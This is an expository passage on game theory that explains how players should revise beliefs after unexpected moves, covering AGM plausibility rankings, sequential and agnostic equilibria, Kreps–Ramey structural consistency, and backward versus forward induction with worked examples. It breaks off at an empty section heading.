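### Ranking histories by plausibility

Bonanno's *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision* builds on a theory of how a rational person should change her mind, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (AGM) published in 1985. A player who follows its principles revises her beliefs as if she had ranked all possible histories by plausibility. When she learns something, she believes that one of the most plausible histories consistent with it has occurred.

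In a game, the players share one plausibility ranking of histories, which has to satisfy two conditions. Adding an action to a history never makes it more plausible. At each information set, at least one action leaves plausibility unchanged, and any such action does so at every history in the set. The strategies use exactly these actions, and the belief at an information set gives positive probability to exactly the most plausible histories there. Bonanno's perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires sequential rationality and Bayes' rule among equally plausible histories.

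Sequential equilibrium requires more, because the sizes of the steps between ranks also matter. Bonanno illustrates this with a tree that fits the two-way entry game plus an option, Leave, that ends the game. The table lists the histories from most to least plausible and numbers them in two ways.

| History | First numbering | Second numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Start; Out | 0 | 0 |
| In1; In1, Accommodate | 1 | 1 |
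| In1, Fight | 2 | 3 |
| In2; In2, Accommodate | 3 | 4 |
| Leave | 4 | 5 |
| In2, Fight | 5 | 6 |

The incumbent cannot tell In1 from In2, so fighting should be equally surprising after either. The first numbering adds 1 for fighting after In1 and 2 after In2, while the second adds 2 after both. Full consistency requires that at least one numbering of the ranking add the same amount after both, so this ranking meets the requirement. Bonanno (2014) showed that adding this requirement and a stricter form of Bayes' rule to his equilibrium gives exactly sequential equilibrium.

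The difference can matter if a bank moves after a fight. Suppose there is no option to leave and the entrant loses money if it comes in, so it stays out. The incumbent gets 0 from accommodating. If it fights, it gets 1 if the bank lends. If the bank refuses, the incumbent gets −1 after In1 and 2 after In2. The bank sees the fight but not how the entrant came in. It gets 0 from refusing, 1 from lending after In1 and −1 from lending after In2.

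If the incumbent is sure of In1 and the bank is sure of In2, the bank refuses, so the incumbent expects −1 from fighting and accommodates. A ranking can support these beliefs by making In1 more plausible than In2, but "In2, Fight" more plausible than "In1, Fight". The strategies and beliefs then form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense. No numbering can support the beliefs, though, because In1 has a lower number than In2, and adding the same amount to both leaves "In1, Fight" below "In2, Fight".

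In a sequential equilibrium, the incumbent and the bank must assign the same probability *m* to In1. If *m* is above one half, the bank lends and fighting is worth 1. If *m* is below one half, the bank refuses and fighting is worth −*m* + 2(1 − *m*) = 2 − 3*m*, which is more than one half. If *m* is one half, fighting is worth at least one half whatever the bank does. The incumbent therefore fights in every sequential equilibrium. It accommodates in the other equilibrium only because the bank treats the fight as evidence about something the incumbent never saw.

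### When a surprise is nobody's doing

All these rules treat an event of probability zero as a sign that somebody departed from the plan. With a continuum of possible moves, such an event can occur even if everyone follows the plan. If chance picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, each number has probability zero, yet one of them is picked. Milchtaich notes that play may even be certain to reach some information set of probability zero with nobody deviating.

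Myerson and Reny (2018), in *Perfect conditional ε-equilibria of multi-stage games with infinite sets of signals*, show why adding small mistakes is not a simple way to restrict beliefs after a surprise. In their example, player 2 sees a number between 0 and 1. With probability 1/3 player 1 chose it, and with probability 2/3 chance picked it at random. Player 2 guesses which, and gets 1 if she is right. Player 1 gets 1 if she guesses that the number is his.

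Suppose player 1 plans to choose 0.5, and player 2 sees 0.3. The obvious inference is that chance picked it. But if we calculate player 2's belief by letting player 1 choose 0.3 by mistake with a small probability *e*, the number comes from player 1 with probability *e*/3 and from chance with probability zero. Bayes' rule then makes her certain that player 1 picked it, however small *e* is. The same happens at every other number, so she would always guess player 1 and be right a third of the time, whereas she would be right two thirds of the time if she always guessed chance.

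In the version published in 2020, Myerson and Reny also let chance make small mistakes. If chance picks exactly 0.3 with a small extra probability *d*, the odds that the number is player 1's are *e* to 2*d*, and player 2 can sensibly attribute it to chance. They also test rationality only at sets of observations with positive probability. There they ask that a player come within a small ε of the best she could do, since a best choice may not exist when there are infinitely many choices.

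Because an ordinary sequence of mistakes cannot cover a continuum, Myerson and Reny use nets, which generalise sequences and can be indexed, for example, by all finite sets of actions instead of by 1, 2, 3 and so on. In finite games, the limits of their equilibria as ε goes to zero are sequential equilibria. In infinite games the strategies may have no limit, so they take limits of the probabilities of outcomes, and they prove that such limits exist for a large class of games. Their approach introduces a new kind of arbitrariness, because some mistakes in the chance moves support equilibria that seem unintuitive, and the modeller has to specify which mistakes to allow.

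### How the rules compare

In finite games, most of these rules can be ordered from strictest to loosest. The exceptions are plain consistency and Bonanno's rule, which lies between full and weak consistency. Neither plain consistency nor a common conditional probability system implies the other. The bank that changed its mind after a random fight satisfies plain consistency but violates the chain rule, while player 2's suspicion of unexpected tests satisfies the chain rule but violates plain consistency. The last column applies to rules combined with sequential rationality.

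| Rule for beliefs | Next weaker rules | Implies subgame perfection? |
|---|---|---|
| Full consistency | Independence property; Bonanno's plausibility ranking | Yes |
| Independence property (Battigalli) | General reasonableness; plain consistency | Yes |
| General reasonableness (Fudenberg and Tirole) | Common conditional probability system | Yes |
| Common conditional probability system (Merotto and Wolitzky) | Bayes' rule from any information set to a later one | Yes |
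| Bayes' rule from any information set to a later one (Mailath) | Weak consistency | Yes |
| Plausibility ranking (Bonanno) | Weak consistency | Yes |
| Plain consistency (Watson) | Bayes' rule between a player's own successive turns | Yes |
| Bayes' rule between a player's own successive turns | Weak consistency | No |
| Weak consistency | None | No |

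## Can a belief about past moves contradict what is expected next?

A player surprised by a move can try to explain it by supposing that everyone has been following a single different strategy profile, one that would have led to her information set. She then derives her belief from that profile by Bayes' rule. A belief system is structurally consistent if such a profile exists for every information set, possibly a different one each time. Kreps and Wilson claimed in 1982 that fully consistent beliefs always have this property, but Kreps and Ramey showed in 1987 that they do not always have it. Kreps and Ramey also found that even when a suitable profile exists, it can contradict what the player is supposed to expect next.

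### Who broke the agreement?

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, give a game that shows how the claim fails. One can read it as a story about an agreement. Players 1 and 2 each keep or break it without seeing what the other does. If both keep it, the game ends and they get 3 each. Otherwise player 3 learns that somebody broke it, but not who, and has to blame one of them. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are then:

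| Who broke it | Player 3 blames 1 | Player 3 blames 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Only player 1** | 1, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 1 |
| **Only player 2** | 1, 4, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| **Both** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose player 3 would blame player 1 with probability *b*. If *b* is at most one half, player 2 does better to keep the agreement whatever player 1 does. Then only player 1 could have broken it, so if play reached player 3 with positive probability, she would blame him with probability 1, which contradicts *b* being at most one half. The same argument with the roles reversed covers larger values of *b*, so both players keep the agreement in every Nash equilibrium. Breaking it would give player 1 an expected 4 − 3*b* and player 2 an expected 1 + 3*b*, so both are willing to keep it only if *b* lies between one third and two thirds.

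Player 3 must therefore be willing to blame either of them, which requires her to think it equally likely that player 1 alone and player 2 alone broke the agreement. Full consistency also requires her to assign probability zero to both having broken it, since two independent small mistakes are far less likely than one. This leaves probability one half for each player having broken it alone.

No strategy profile produces the belief that exactly one of the two players broke the agreement and that it could have been either. If both break it with positive probability, there is a positive probability that both did. If one of them never breaks it, there is zero probability that he alone did. Yet every sequential equilibrium of the game depends on player 3 holding such a belief.

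### Who moved first?

Player 3 has the last move in that game, so her belief cannot conflict with any expectation about later moves. In Kreps and Ramey's best-known game it can. Chance decides with equal probability whether the order of play is 1-2-3 or 3-2-1, and nobody sees the result. The first mover can quit, which ends the game, or proceed. If the first mover proceeds, player 2 can guess the order or pass. If he passes, the last mover also chooses between quitting and proceeding, though this no longer affects anybody's payoff. Players 1 and 3 cannot tell whether they are moving first or last, so each has one information set covering both cases. Milchtaich gives these payoffs:

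| What happens | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| First mover quits | 1, 0, 1 |
| Player 2 guesses the order correctly | 0, 3, 0 |
| Player 2 guesses wrongly | 3, 0, 3 |
| Player 2 passes | 0, 2, 0 |

Let player 1 proceed with probability *x* and player 3 with probability *y*. If either number is positive, player 2 may get to move, and he then believes that player 1 moved first with probability

*x* / (*x* + *y*).

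Suppose *x* is at least as large as *y*. Player 2 then gets at most 1.5 from guessing that player 3 moved first, and 2 from passing, so he never makes that guess. But player 1 gains from proceeding only if player 2 wrongly guesses that player 3 moved first. Player 1 should therefore quit, so *x* is zero, and *y* is zero too because it is no larger than *x*. The same argument applies when *y* is larger. In every Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 3 both quit for certain.

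To keep players 1 and 3 quitting, player 2 must make each guess with probability at most one third, because proceeding gives the first mover 3 times the probability of a wrong guess. He therefore passes at least a third of the time. Passing is a best choice only if he gives each order a probability between one third and two thirds. Full consistency allows such beliefs. For example, each order has probability one half if players 1 and 3 are equally likely to proceed by mistake.

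Any single strategy profile that explains this belief must have *x* equal to *y*, with both positive. Player 3 uses the same strategy whether she moves first or last, so if player 2 thinks she might have proceeded as first mover, he must also think she might proceed as last mover when player 1 moved first. But sequential rationality requires him to expect the last mover to quit for certain, as the equilibrium strategies specify, so his belief about past moves contradicts what he expects next.

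Player 2 could keep the mismatch small by setting *x* and *y* at one in a thousand. But his belief about the order is also one half if both are 1, and then he should expect the last mover to proceed for certain. The belief system records only the one half, not *x* and *y*. The difference doesn't matter to him in this game because the last move has no effect on payoffs, but the definition doesn't rule out games where it does. Kreps and Ramey concluded that structural consistency conflicts in spirit with sequential rationality.

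### Averaging over explanations

Kreps and Ramey repaired this by letting a player average over several explanations. In the order game, player 2 can assign probability one half each to the hypotheses that only player 1 departed from the equilibrium and that only player 3 did. If only player 1 departed, player 1 moved first and player 3 will quit. If only player 3 departed, player 3 moved first and player 1 will quit. Either way, player 2 expects the last mover to keep to the equilibrium.

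Beliefs of this kind are called convex structurally consistent. At each information set, they are a weighted average of beliefs, each with a single explanation that agrees with the equilibrium strategies from that point on. Kreps and Ramey proved that all fully consistent beliefs have this weaker property. Player 3's beliefs in the agreement game can also have it, since player 3 can average over "only player 1 broke it" and "only player 2 broke it".

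The repair makes player 2's beliefs correlated, since he now thinks that player 1 is disposed to proceed exactly when player 3 is not, even though the players choose independently. This need not be absurd. If no action ever has a probability of exactly zero, two independent mistakes almost never coincide, so someone who learns that at least one mistake has occurred can conclude that there was only one. But Kreps and Ramey saw that a player who accepts this correlation may find other kinds just as reasonable, including kinds that sequential equilibrium forbids. For example, player 2 might suspect that a rumour has made both of the others inclined to proceed. He would then be right to expect the last mover to proceed, which is the expectation that the repair was meant to avoid.

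### The smallest explanation

Structural consistency is also too permissive in some games, as another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples shows. Player 1 goes Left or Right, and gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left whatever happens next. Player 2 does not see this move and either stops or continues. If he continues, player 3 chooses Left or Right, also without seeing player 1's move, and gets 1 if her choice differs from player 1's and 0 if it matches. If player 1 went Right, player 2 gets 1 from stopping, 2 from continuing if player 3 chooses Left, and 0 from continuing if she chooses Right.

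Suppose player 1 plans to go Right, player 2 plans to stop, and player 3 plans to choose Right. If player 2 continues instead, player 3 can justify her plan by being certain that player 1 went Left. A single profile, in which player 1 goes Left and player 2 continues, explains that belief. But player 2's deviation alone explains why player 3 has to move, and she has no evidence that player 1 deviated too. In the game's only sequential equilibrium, player 3 believes that player 1 went Right, so she chooses Left. Player 2 therefore continues.

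Milchtaich bases a rule for beliefs on this idea of assuming no more deviations than necessary. Suppose play cannot reach an information set under the strategy profile σ. Let *A* be a set of actions to which σ gives probability zero, each at a different information set, and let σ + *A* be the profile in which players take those actions with certainty and otherwise follow σ. The set *A* is minimally sufficient if play can reach the information set under σ + *A* but not under σ + *B* for any proper subset *B* of *A*. A belief is strongly consistent if it follows by Bayes' rule from σ + *A* for some minimally sufficient *A*.

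In the example above, the only such set contains player 2's decision to continue, so player 3 must believe that player 1 went Right. In the two-way entry game of earlier sections there are two sets, one with In1 and one with In2, so the incumbent must be certain of one or the other, and either is allowed. A minimal set need not have the fewest departures. If one route to an information set takes a single departure and another takes departures by two players, both sets are minimal as long as neither contains the other.

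These explanations never change expectations about future play. If *A* is minimally sufficient, every path to the information set under σ + *A* includes every action in *A*, because otherwise a smaller set would suffice. With perfect recall, no path passes through the same information set twice. Every departure from σ therefore lies in the past, and σ + *A* agrees with σ at every information set that play can still reach, even if the player now moving changes her plans.

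In the order game, the set containing only player 1's decision to proceed is minimally sufficient. It leads to player 2 only when player 1 moved first, and player 3 is then still expected to quit. The set in which both proceed, which caused the problem, is not minimal. But each of the two minimal sets makes player 2 certain of the order, and he should then guess it instead of passing. He must be unsure in any equilibrium, so he still has to average over the two sets.

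Milchtaich proves that, in general, every strongly consistent belief is fully consistent, and every fully consistent belief is an average of strongly consistent ones. To prove the first part, suppose each action in *A* occurs by mistake with a small probability *e*, and every other unplanned action with probability of order *e* to the power *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of actions in *A*. Any explanation that needs an action outside *A* then becomes negligible as *e* shrinks.

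The explanation with the fewest departures from the plan is not always the most convincing. In one of Milchtaich's games, player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 0, or come in. If he comes in, both players simultaneously choose Left or Right. Each gets 1 if both choose Left, −1 if both choose Right, −3 if only player 1 chooses Left, and −2 if only player 2 does. Suppose player 1 plans to stay out, and both plan to choose Right if he comes in. If he does come in, the explanation with the fewest departures is that he departed once and will now choose Right. But coming in and choosing Right always leaves him worse off than staying out, whereas coming in and choosing Left could give him 1. Player 2 therefore has good reason to suspect a second departure and choose Left too. If the game tree puts player 2's choice before player 1's choice of Left or Right, the same suspicion concerns a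 future move, and player 2 cannot act on it under sequential rationality.

### Playing well under every belief

Sequential equilibrium requires the strategies to be optimal under at least one fully consistent belief system. Milchtaich objects that people often think of an equilibrium as a self-enforcing convention, but a belief about a situation that never arises can be neither a convention nor self-enforcing. His alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires the strategies to be optimal under every fully consistent belief system.

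One can check this without mentioning beliefs. For each information set, each minimally sufficient set *A* and each action *a* available there, the mover's expected payoff *u* must satisfy

*u*(σ + *A*) ≥ *u*(σ + *A* + *a*).

Only strongly consistent beliefs need to be tested, because a plan that is best under each of several beliefs is also best under any average of them. There are never more of these beliefs than points in the information set. It is also enough to test one change of action at a time. The definition involves no sequences of mistakes, so it applies to games with a continuum of actions, but it still has the problem that a number picked by chance can look like somebody's deliberate choice.

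The requirement is so strict that some simple games have no such equilibrium. One of Milchtaich's examples fits the entry story, with a payoff α to the entrant for staying out:

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | α, 2 | α, 2 |
| **In1** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **In2** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

If α is above 2, the entrant stays out whatever it expects. Unexpected entry then has two minimal explanations, In1 and In2. The incumbent should accommodate if it is certain of In1 and fight if it is certain of In2, so no plan is best in both cases. The game therefore has no agnostic sequential equilibrium, even though its outcome is clear. Selten's horse has none either. In all its sequential equilibria, player 3 must be willing to make the reply that is best if player 2 went Down, but that reply is wrong if player 1 did. The order game also has none, for a similar reason.

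Milchtaich addresses this by letting a solution leave some choices open. An agnostic sequential polyequilibrium gives each player a set of strategies instead of one. It may exclude a strategy only if some strategy in the set does at least as well at each of the player's information sets, against any strategies in the other players' sets and under every strongly consistent belief. In the entry game with α above 2, the solution "the entrant stays out, and the incumbent may plan anything" meets this condition and fully determines the outcome.

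Such a solution always exists, because the set of all strategies qualifies, but that set rules nothing out. In the order game, concluding that players 1 and 3 quit would require excluding the strategy in which player 2 always guesses that player 1 moved first. No other strategy does as well when player 1 did move first, so it cannot be excluded. Player 3 does better to proceed against that strategy. Players 1 and 3 therefore do not both quit for certain in any polyequilibrium, although they do in every Nash equilibrium.

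In other games the concept gives a more precise answer than the usual concepts do. Suppose a dollar is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow one. Player 1 knows which and offers to sell the information at a price of her choosing. Player 2 can pay and open the right box, or refuse and open one box, perhaps chosen by tossing a coin. Any price from 0 to 1/2 is possible in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because Player 2 can treat every other price as proof that the money is in the blue box and refuse to pay it.

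Suppose a polyequilibrium gives player 1 less than 1/2, and consider a price above that payoff but still below 1/2. The polyequilibrium would have to rule out player 2 accepting this price. But opening the blue box is worse than accepting if the money is in the yellow one, opening the yellow box is worse if the money is in the blue one, and choosing a box by coin toss is worth only 1/2, which is less than he keeps by paying. Acceptance therefore cannot be ruled out, and player 1 would ask for the higher price. Her only possible polyequilibrium payoff is 1/2.

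Agnostic equilibria become more common and sequential equilibria rarer when fewer beliefs count as reasonable. The Beer-Quiche game, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in 1987, shows both effects. Player 1 is weak with probability 0.1 and strong with probability 0.9, and only he knows which. He has beer or quiche for breakfast, and player 2 sees his choice and decides whether to challenge him to a duel. Player 1 prefers quiche if he is weak and beer if he is strong. He gets 1 for having the breakfast he prefers, and 2 more if there is no duel. Player 2 gets 1 for fighting a weak opponent or for not fighting a strong one.

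The game has two pure-strategy equilibria. In one, both types have beer and player 2 would fight anyone who had quiche. In the other, both have quiche and player 2 would fight anyone who had beer. Both are sequential equilibria, but neither is agnostic, because player 2 should not fight if he believes the unexpected breakfast came from a strong player.

Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion rules out the belief that a deviation came from a type that could only lose by deviating. In the beer equilibrium, a strong player gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, while a weak player gets 2 and could get 3 from quiche. Quiche must therefore come from a weak player, so player 2 is right to fight, and the equilibrium becomes agnostic. By the same reasoning, beer in the quiche equilibrium must come from a strong player. Player 2 should then not fight, so strong players switch to beer and the equilibrium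 fails. The two concepts agree here only because the criterion leaves just one belief after each unexpected move.

### When the conflict cannot arise

A belief about past moves can contradict what is expected next only if some information set has points both before and after the surprised player's turn, as those of players 1 and 3 do in the order game. No information set is like that when players always know what stage the game has reached, as in poker or alternating-offer bargaining. A player can then revise her beliefs about earlier moves without changing her forecast of later ones, because the earlier and later moves belong to different information sets. Osborne and Rubinstein accept that sequential equilibrium can be unappealing in games where one information set can come both before and after another.

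The problem in the agreement game arises instead because player 3 knows that somebody departed from the plan but not who, so she cannot separate her views of players 1 and 2. In games with observable deviators, a player can always tell who caused a surprise, so she can form a view of each opponent's strategy separately. Together, these views make up a single strategy profile that explains her belief.

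Neither difficulty arises at an information set with only one minimal explanation, because full consistency then allows only the belief that follows from that explanation. There is always just one minimal explanation when a player could have reached the information set by changing only her own strategy.

In the games that Watson studied, one player informs others about a move of chance. Plain consistency makes the others attribute every surprise in these games to the informer, so they have a single profile that explains it. Myerson made essentially the same assumption in 1983, in a study of how someone with private information should design the rules under which others report theirs.

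## When does rationality alone settle what players expect next?

In sequential equilibrium and competing solution concepts, a player forecasts later moves by assuming that everyone will follow the equilibrium strategies. This works only if the players already know which equilibrium they are in, perhaps from custom, an earlier agreement or long experience. Without any of these, she can still form a conjecture about the others' moves from their payoffs. In the entry game of the first section, an entrant that knows the incumbent's payoffs and thinks the incumbent is rational will expect accommodation, even if the two firms have never met.

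Rationality alone does not always settle what players expect next. If two friends must each pick a concert without seeing the other's choice, either concert is the best pick for someone who expects to meet the other there. Custom might settle which one they expect. After a surprising move, what a player expects also depends on how they explain it.

### Perfect information without ties

The clearest case is a game with perfect information and no relevant ties. A game has no relevant ties if a player choosing between actions is never indifferent between end points that can follow different actions.

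Suppose that all players are rational and that each of them, wherever she might have to move, is certain that the others will choose rationally from then on, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on without end. At any last decision point, the mover has exactly one best action. The second-to-last mover foresees that action, so she has exactly one best action too. The player before her can foresee her choice only by believing that she is rational and that she expects the last mover to be rational. Each step back towards the start of the tree uses one more level of beliefs about beliefs, and the result is the backward-induction strategies.

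Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2012) show in *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games* that certainty at the start of the game is not enough for this argument. In their example, Ann's firm chooses high or low output, and Bob's firm sees her choice before making its own. Both firms get 0 if both choose high and 2 if both choose low. Otherwise the firm with high output gets 3 and the other gets 1. By backward induction, Bob chooses the opposite of Ann's output, so she chooses high and gets 3.

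Now suppose Ann is certain that she will choose low and that Bob will make no irrational move in the actual course of play. She is then certain only that he would reply rationally to low output. She can still believe that he would answer high output with high output, which would leave her with 0, so she chooses low and gets 1. To restore the backward-induction outcome, she must also be certain that Bob would reply rationally to high output.

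### The doubt after a surprise

Should players keep that certainty after a move that a rational player would not have made? The table gives the payoffs, with Ann's first, for two games in which Ann and Bob alternate and each has two turns to stop or continue. Philip Reny devised the first game, and the second is a centipede game.

| Who stops the game | Reny's game | Centipede game |
|---|---|---|
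| Ann, at her first turn | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Bob, at his first turn | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Ann, at her second turn | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Bob, at his second turn | 0, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Nobody | 4, 0 | 5, 3 |

Under backward induction, each player in both games stops at every turn, so Ann ends the game at once. Bob plans to stop at his first turn because he expects Ann to stop at her second. He inferred this from the belief that she is rational, expects him to be rational, and so on. Such a player would not continue at the start, so if Ann does, at least one of his beliefs about her is false, and he does not know which. If he now thinks that she always continues, he should continue as well and stop at his last turn, which gives him a payoff of 3 in Reny's game or 4 in the centipede.

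In the centipede game, this doubt could even make it rational for Ann to depart from backward induction. If she expects Bob to draw that conclusion and continue, she can continue first and then stop on her next turn for 3, instead of stopping at once for 1.

Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, argued that it is hard to justify sequentially rational play in parts of a game that players can reach only by violating sequential rationality. Ken Binmore and Robert Stalnaker made related objections later in the 1990s. By contrast, Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome when there are no relevant ties. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains this theorem. The book chapter *Extensive Games* finds it ironic that theorists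 usually agree on which beliefs justify a given solution, but disagree widely about which beliefs justify backward induction.

Aumann and Reny are partly answering different questions. Aumann's model gives each player one body of knowledge for the whole game. Rationality is common knowledge in the model, so Ann never continues, and the model does not describe how Bob would change his mind if she did. Reny's objection is about that change of mind. The proof sketched above avoids the problem only by assuming that Bob stays certain about Ann's future moves whatever she does.

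### Treating a surprise as a mistake

One can defend that assumption by separating beliefs about past moves from beliefs about future ones. *Belief in the opponents' future rationality* (Perea, 2014) studies players who believe at every stage that their opponents will choose rationally from then on. Under common belief in future rationality, they also believe that their opponents believe this, and so on. These beliefs don't require past moves to have been rational. If Ann continues at the start, Bob can conclude that she slipped and still expect her to stop at her next turn.

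To make the idea of a slip precise, a model must distinguish what a player plans from what she does, but most models use a single strategy to describe both. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, treat a plan as a player's beliefs about her own behavior, which her moves may contradict. They assume that players plan optimally, and that at every point each player expects the others to follow their plans from then on, even if they have failed to do so before. They also assume that at every point everyone is certain of all this, everyone is certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on. In games with perfect information and no relevant ties, these assumptions imply that the players' plans are the backward-induction strategies.

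Bob can hold these beliefs after any surprise because they concern how Ann thinks, and he can always treat a move that does not fit her supposed plan as a failure to carry it out. This answers the charge that backward induction rests on contradictory beliefs, but it does not show that Bob ought to reason this way. In a long centipede game, he would have to dismiss Ann's tenth departure from the plan as a slip just as readily as her first.

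In games with simultaneous moves, the same assumptions lead to a set of possible strategies instead of a single one. Antonio Penta and Perea each proposed this solution, known as backward rationalizability. Perea's backward dominance procedure computes a closely related set. For each information set separately, it removes every strategy that some other strategy is certain to beat there or at a later information set, and repeats this with the strategies that remain.

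Bonanno (2014), in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction*, obtains the result without specifying what players would do at points they never reach, an approach also used in the later work described in the first section. In this model, each mover is rational, expects later movers to be rational, expects them to expect the same of those who follow, and so on. The possible outcomes are those left by a procedure that starts at the last information sets, deletes choices that some other choice is certain to beat, and works back to the start. With perfect information and no relevant ties, this again gives the backward-induction outcome.

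### Testing a plan only where it can lead

Reny himself responded by weakening the requirement of sequential rationality. Under weak sequential rationality, a player's strategy has to be optimal only at the information sets that the strategy itself does not rule out. The incumbent's empty threat in the entry game still fails this test, because the entrant's choice, not the incumbent's, keeps play from reaching the incumbent.

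In Reny's game, a Nash equilibrium can pass the weaker test without being subgame perfect. Suppose Ann plans to stop at her first turn but to continue if she ever gets a second one, while Bob plans to continue at his first turn and stop at his last. Continuing at her second turn would be a mistake for Ann, since it would give her 0 instead of 2. The weaker test ignores this mistake because she never reaches that turn if she follows her plan to stop at the start. Bob's plan is optimal given what he expects of Ann, because if she did continue at the start, it would give him 3, while stopping at his first turn would give him 2. Ann does best by stopping at the start, which gives her 3.

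Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021) prove in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* that, if a player's beliefs follow Bayes' rule from each of her information sets to later ones, any strategy that passes the weaker test produces the same observable behavior as some strategy that passes the full test under the same beliefs. Here Ann could replace "continue" with "stop" at her second turn without any observable difference. But Bob's plan depends on what he expects her to do there, so the change would make his plan wrong. Reny showed that adding restrictions on beliefs to the weaker test can guarantee the backward-induction outcome in almost all games with perfect information.

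### Why would Ann go out?

The concert game from the first section shows what happens when Bob looks for a reason behind a surprising move. Ann and Bob each get 2 if Ann stays home. If she goes out, they simultaneously choose between concerts B and S. Ann gets 3 and Bob 1 if both choose B, Ann gets 1 and Bob 3 if both choose S, and both get 0 if they choose differently.

In one subgame perfect equilibrium, Ann stays home because she expects that both of them would choose S if she went out. Backward reasoning considers only future rationality, so it allows this expectation. Once Ann is out, each concert is a rational choice for someone who expects the other person to be there. If Ann unexpectedly goes out, Bob thinks that she meant to stay home, slipped, and will now follow the rest of her plan by going to S. He therefore goes to S too, which makes staying home the better plan for Ann.

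But Bob can explain her move another way. Going out and choosing S gives Ann at most 1, and she could have had 2 by staying home. If she went out on purpose, she must be planning to choose B, so Bob should choose B too. Ann can foresee this, so she goes out and gets 3. This kind of reasoning is called forward induction because it uses past moves to predict later ones. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, traces it to Elon Kohlberg, who presented it in 1981. In 1986 Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens explained it through a short speech by the player who enters such a game. She points out that she gave up a sure payoff of 2 and asks the other player to think about why.

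The argument depends on comparing whole plans, because neither going out nor choosing S is a bad action in itself. Only the combination is certain to do worse than staying home. Milchtaich points out that a criterion proposed by Andrew McLennan in 1985, which counts dominated actions one at a time, does not capture this in a similar game. Milchtaich suggests that players should prefer explanations in which nobody has used a strategy that is certain to do worse than another.

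Whether Bob should infer that Ann will choose B depends on whether he thinks she more likely went out by mistake or on purpose. If she pressed the wrong button, her going out is no evidence about which concert she will choose. But if people in her position rarely make that mistake, B is a much better guess than the other concert.

### Strong belief in rationality

*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) formalizes this way of revising beliefs. A player strongly believes a claim if she is certain of it at the start and stays certain at every later point that does not contradict it. Going out does not contradict Ann's rationality, because she may be hoping to meet Bob at B. So if Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he must expect her to choose B.

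Strong belief is unusual in that a stronger initial belief can leave a player with more freedom after a surprise. Suppose Bob strongly believes the combined claim that Ann is rational and expects him to choose S. If this were true, she would stay home. So if she goes out, the claim is false, and Bob may give up either half of it, including her rationality. He may then expect her at S and go there himself. As a result, if both players take it for granted that Ann expects S, staying home is again consistent with forward induction. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) reports that a version of strong belief for cautious players has the same property.

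Strong rationalizability, a procedure that David Pearce introduced in 1984, applies strong belief repeatedly without assuming any equilibrium. In the concert game, it takes three rounds:

1. Keep the plans that are optimal, wherever they can lead, under some beliefs. This removes only Ann's plan to go out and choose S.
2. Keep the plans that are optimal for a player who strongly believes that the other uses a plan from round 1. If Ann goes out, Bob must expect B, so only his plan to choose B remains.
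3. Ann, now certain that Bob would choose B, goes out and chooses B too.

In longer games, each later round requires a player to strongly believe the results of all the earlier rounds, not just the latest. If an opponent's move contradicts the most sophisticated account of their behavior, the player falls back on the most sophisticated one that still fits. Battigalli calls this the best-rationalization principle.

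In the centipede game, this principle leads Bob to the backward-induction plan without assuming that players make mistakes. If Ann continues at the start, he has to give up the idea that she has followed the whole argument, but he can still think that she is rational and certain that he is rational too. She would then know that he would stop at his last turn, and may have continued in the hope that he would continue at his first. In that case she will stop at her second turn, so he should stop now. Ann foresees this and stops at the start. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use the example to show that the principle makes strong assumptions about how players revise their beliefs, since Bob must credit Ann with the highest degree of sophistication consistent with her surprising move.

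In Reny's game, forward and backward induction give Bob different plans. If Ann continues and then stops, she gets at most 2, less than the 3 she could have had by stopping at the start. A rational Ann who continues must therefore hope for the 4 she would get if nobody ever stopped, so Bob expects her to continue again. Under forward induction, he therefore continues too and plans to stop at his last turn, where he gets 3. Under backward induction, he would stop at his first turn. Ann stops at once in either case, because a rational Bob would never let her have the 4.

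Battigalli proved in 1997 that forward and backward induction lead to the same outcome in every game with perfect information and no relevant ties. Guarino extends the result to games in which players know only how the others rank the outcomes, not the others' attitudes to risk. In these games, rationality determines what will happen whichever way players explain surprises, but not what Bob would expect if Ann surprised him.

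When some moves are simultaneous, strong and backward rationalizability can also differ in the outcomes they allow. If players see all past actions, backward rationalizability allows every outcome that strong rationalizability allows, and sometimes more. In the concert game, strong rationalizability allows only the outcome where Ann and Bob meet at B, while backward rationalizability also allows Ann to stay home, or to go to B while Bob goes to S.

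Forward induction can also serve as a test of equilibria. In *On Forward Induction*, Govindan and Wilson (2009) consider equilibria that satisfy Reny's weaker form of rationality. They call a strategy relevant for an outcome if, in some such equilibrium with that outcome, it is an optimal reply at every point it can reach. An outcome passes their test if it results from such an equilibrium in which players believe, at every point that relevant strategies can reach, that the others are using relevant strategies. For the outcome in which Ann stays home, going out to choose B is relevant, because it is as good as staying home if Bob would choose B with probability two thirds. Going out to choose S is never relevant. Bob must therefore expect B if Ann goes out, and the outcome fails the test.

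*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a "historical equilibrium", in which players choose complete plans and anticipate that others will infer those plans from the moves they see. Players do not optimise afresh at each point as if the past carried no information. The paper applies the concept to centipede games.

### Three rules for changing one's mind

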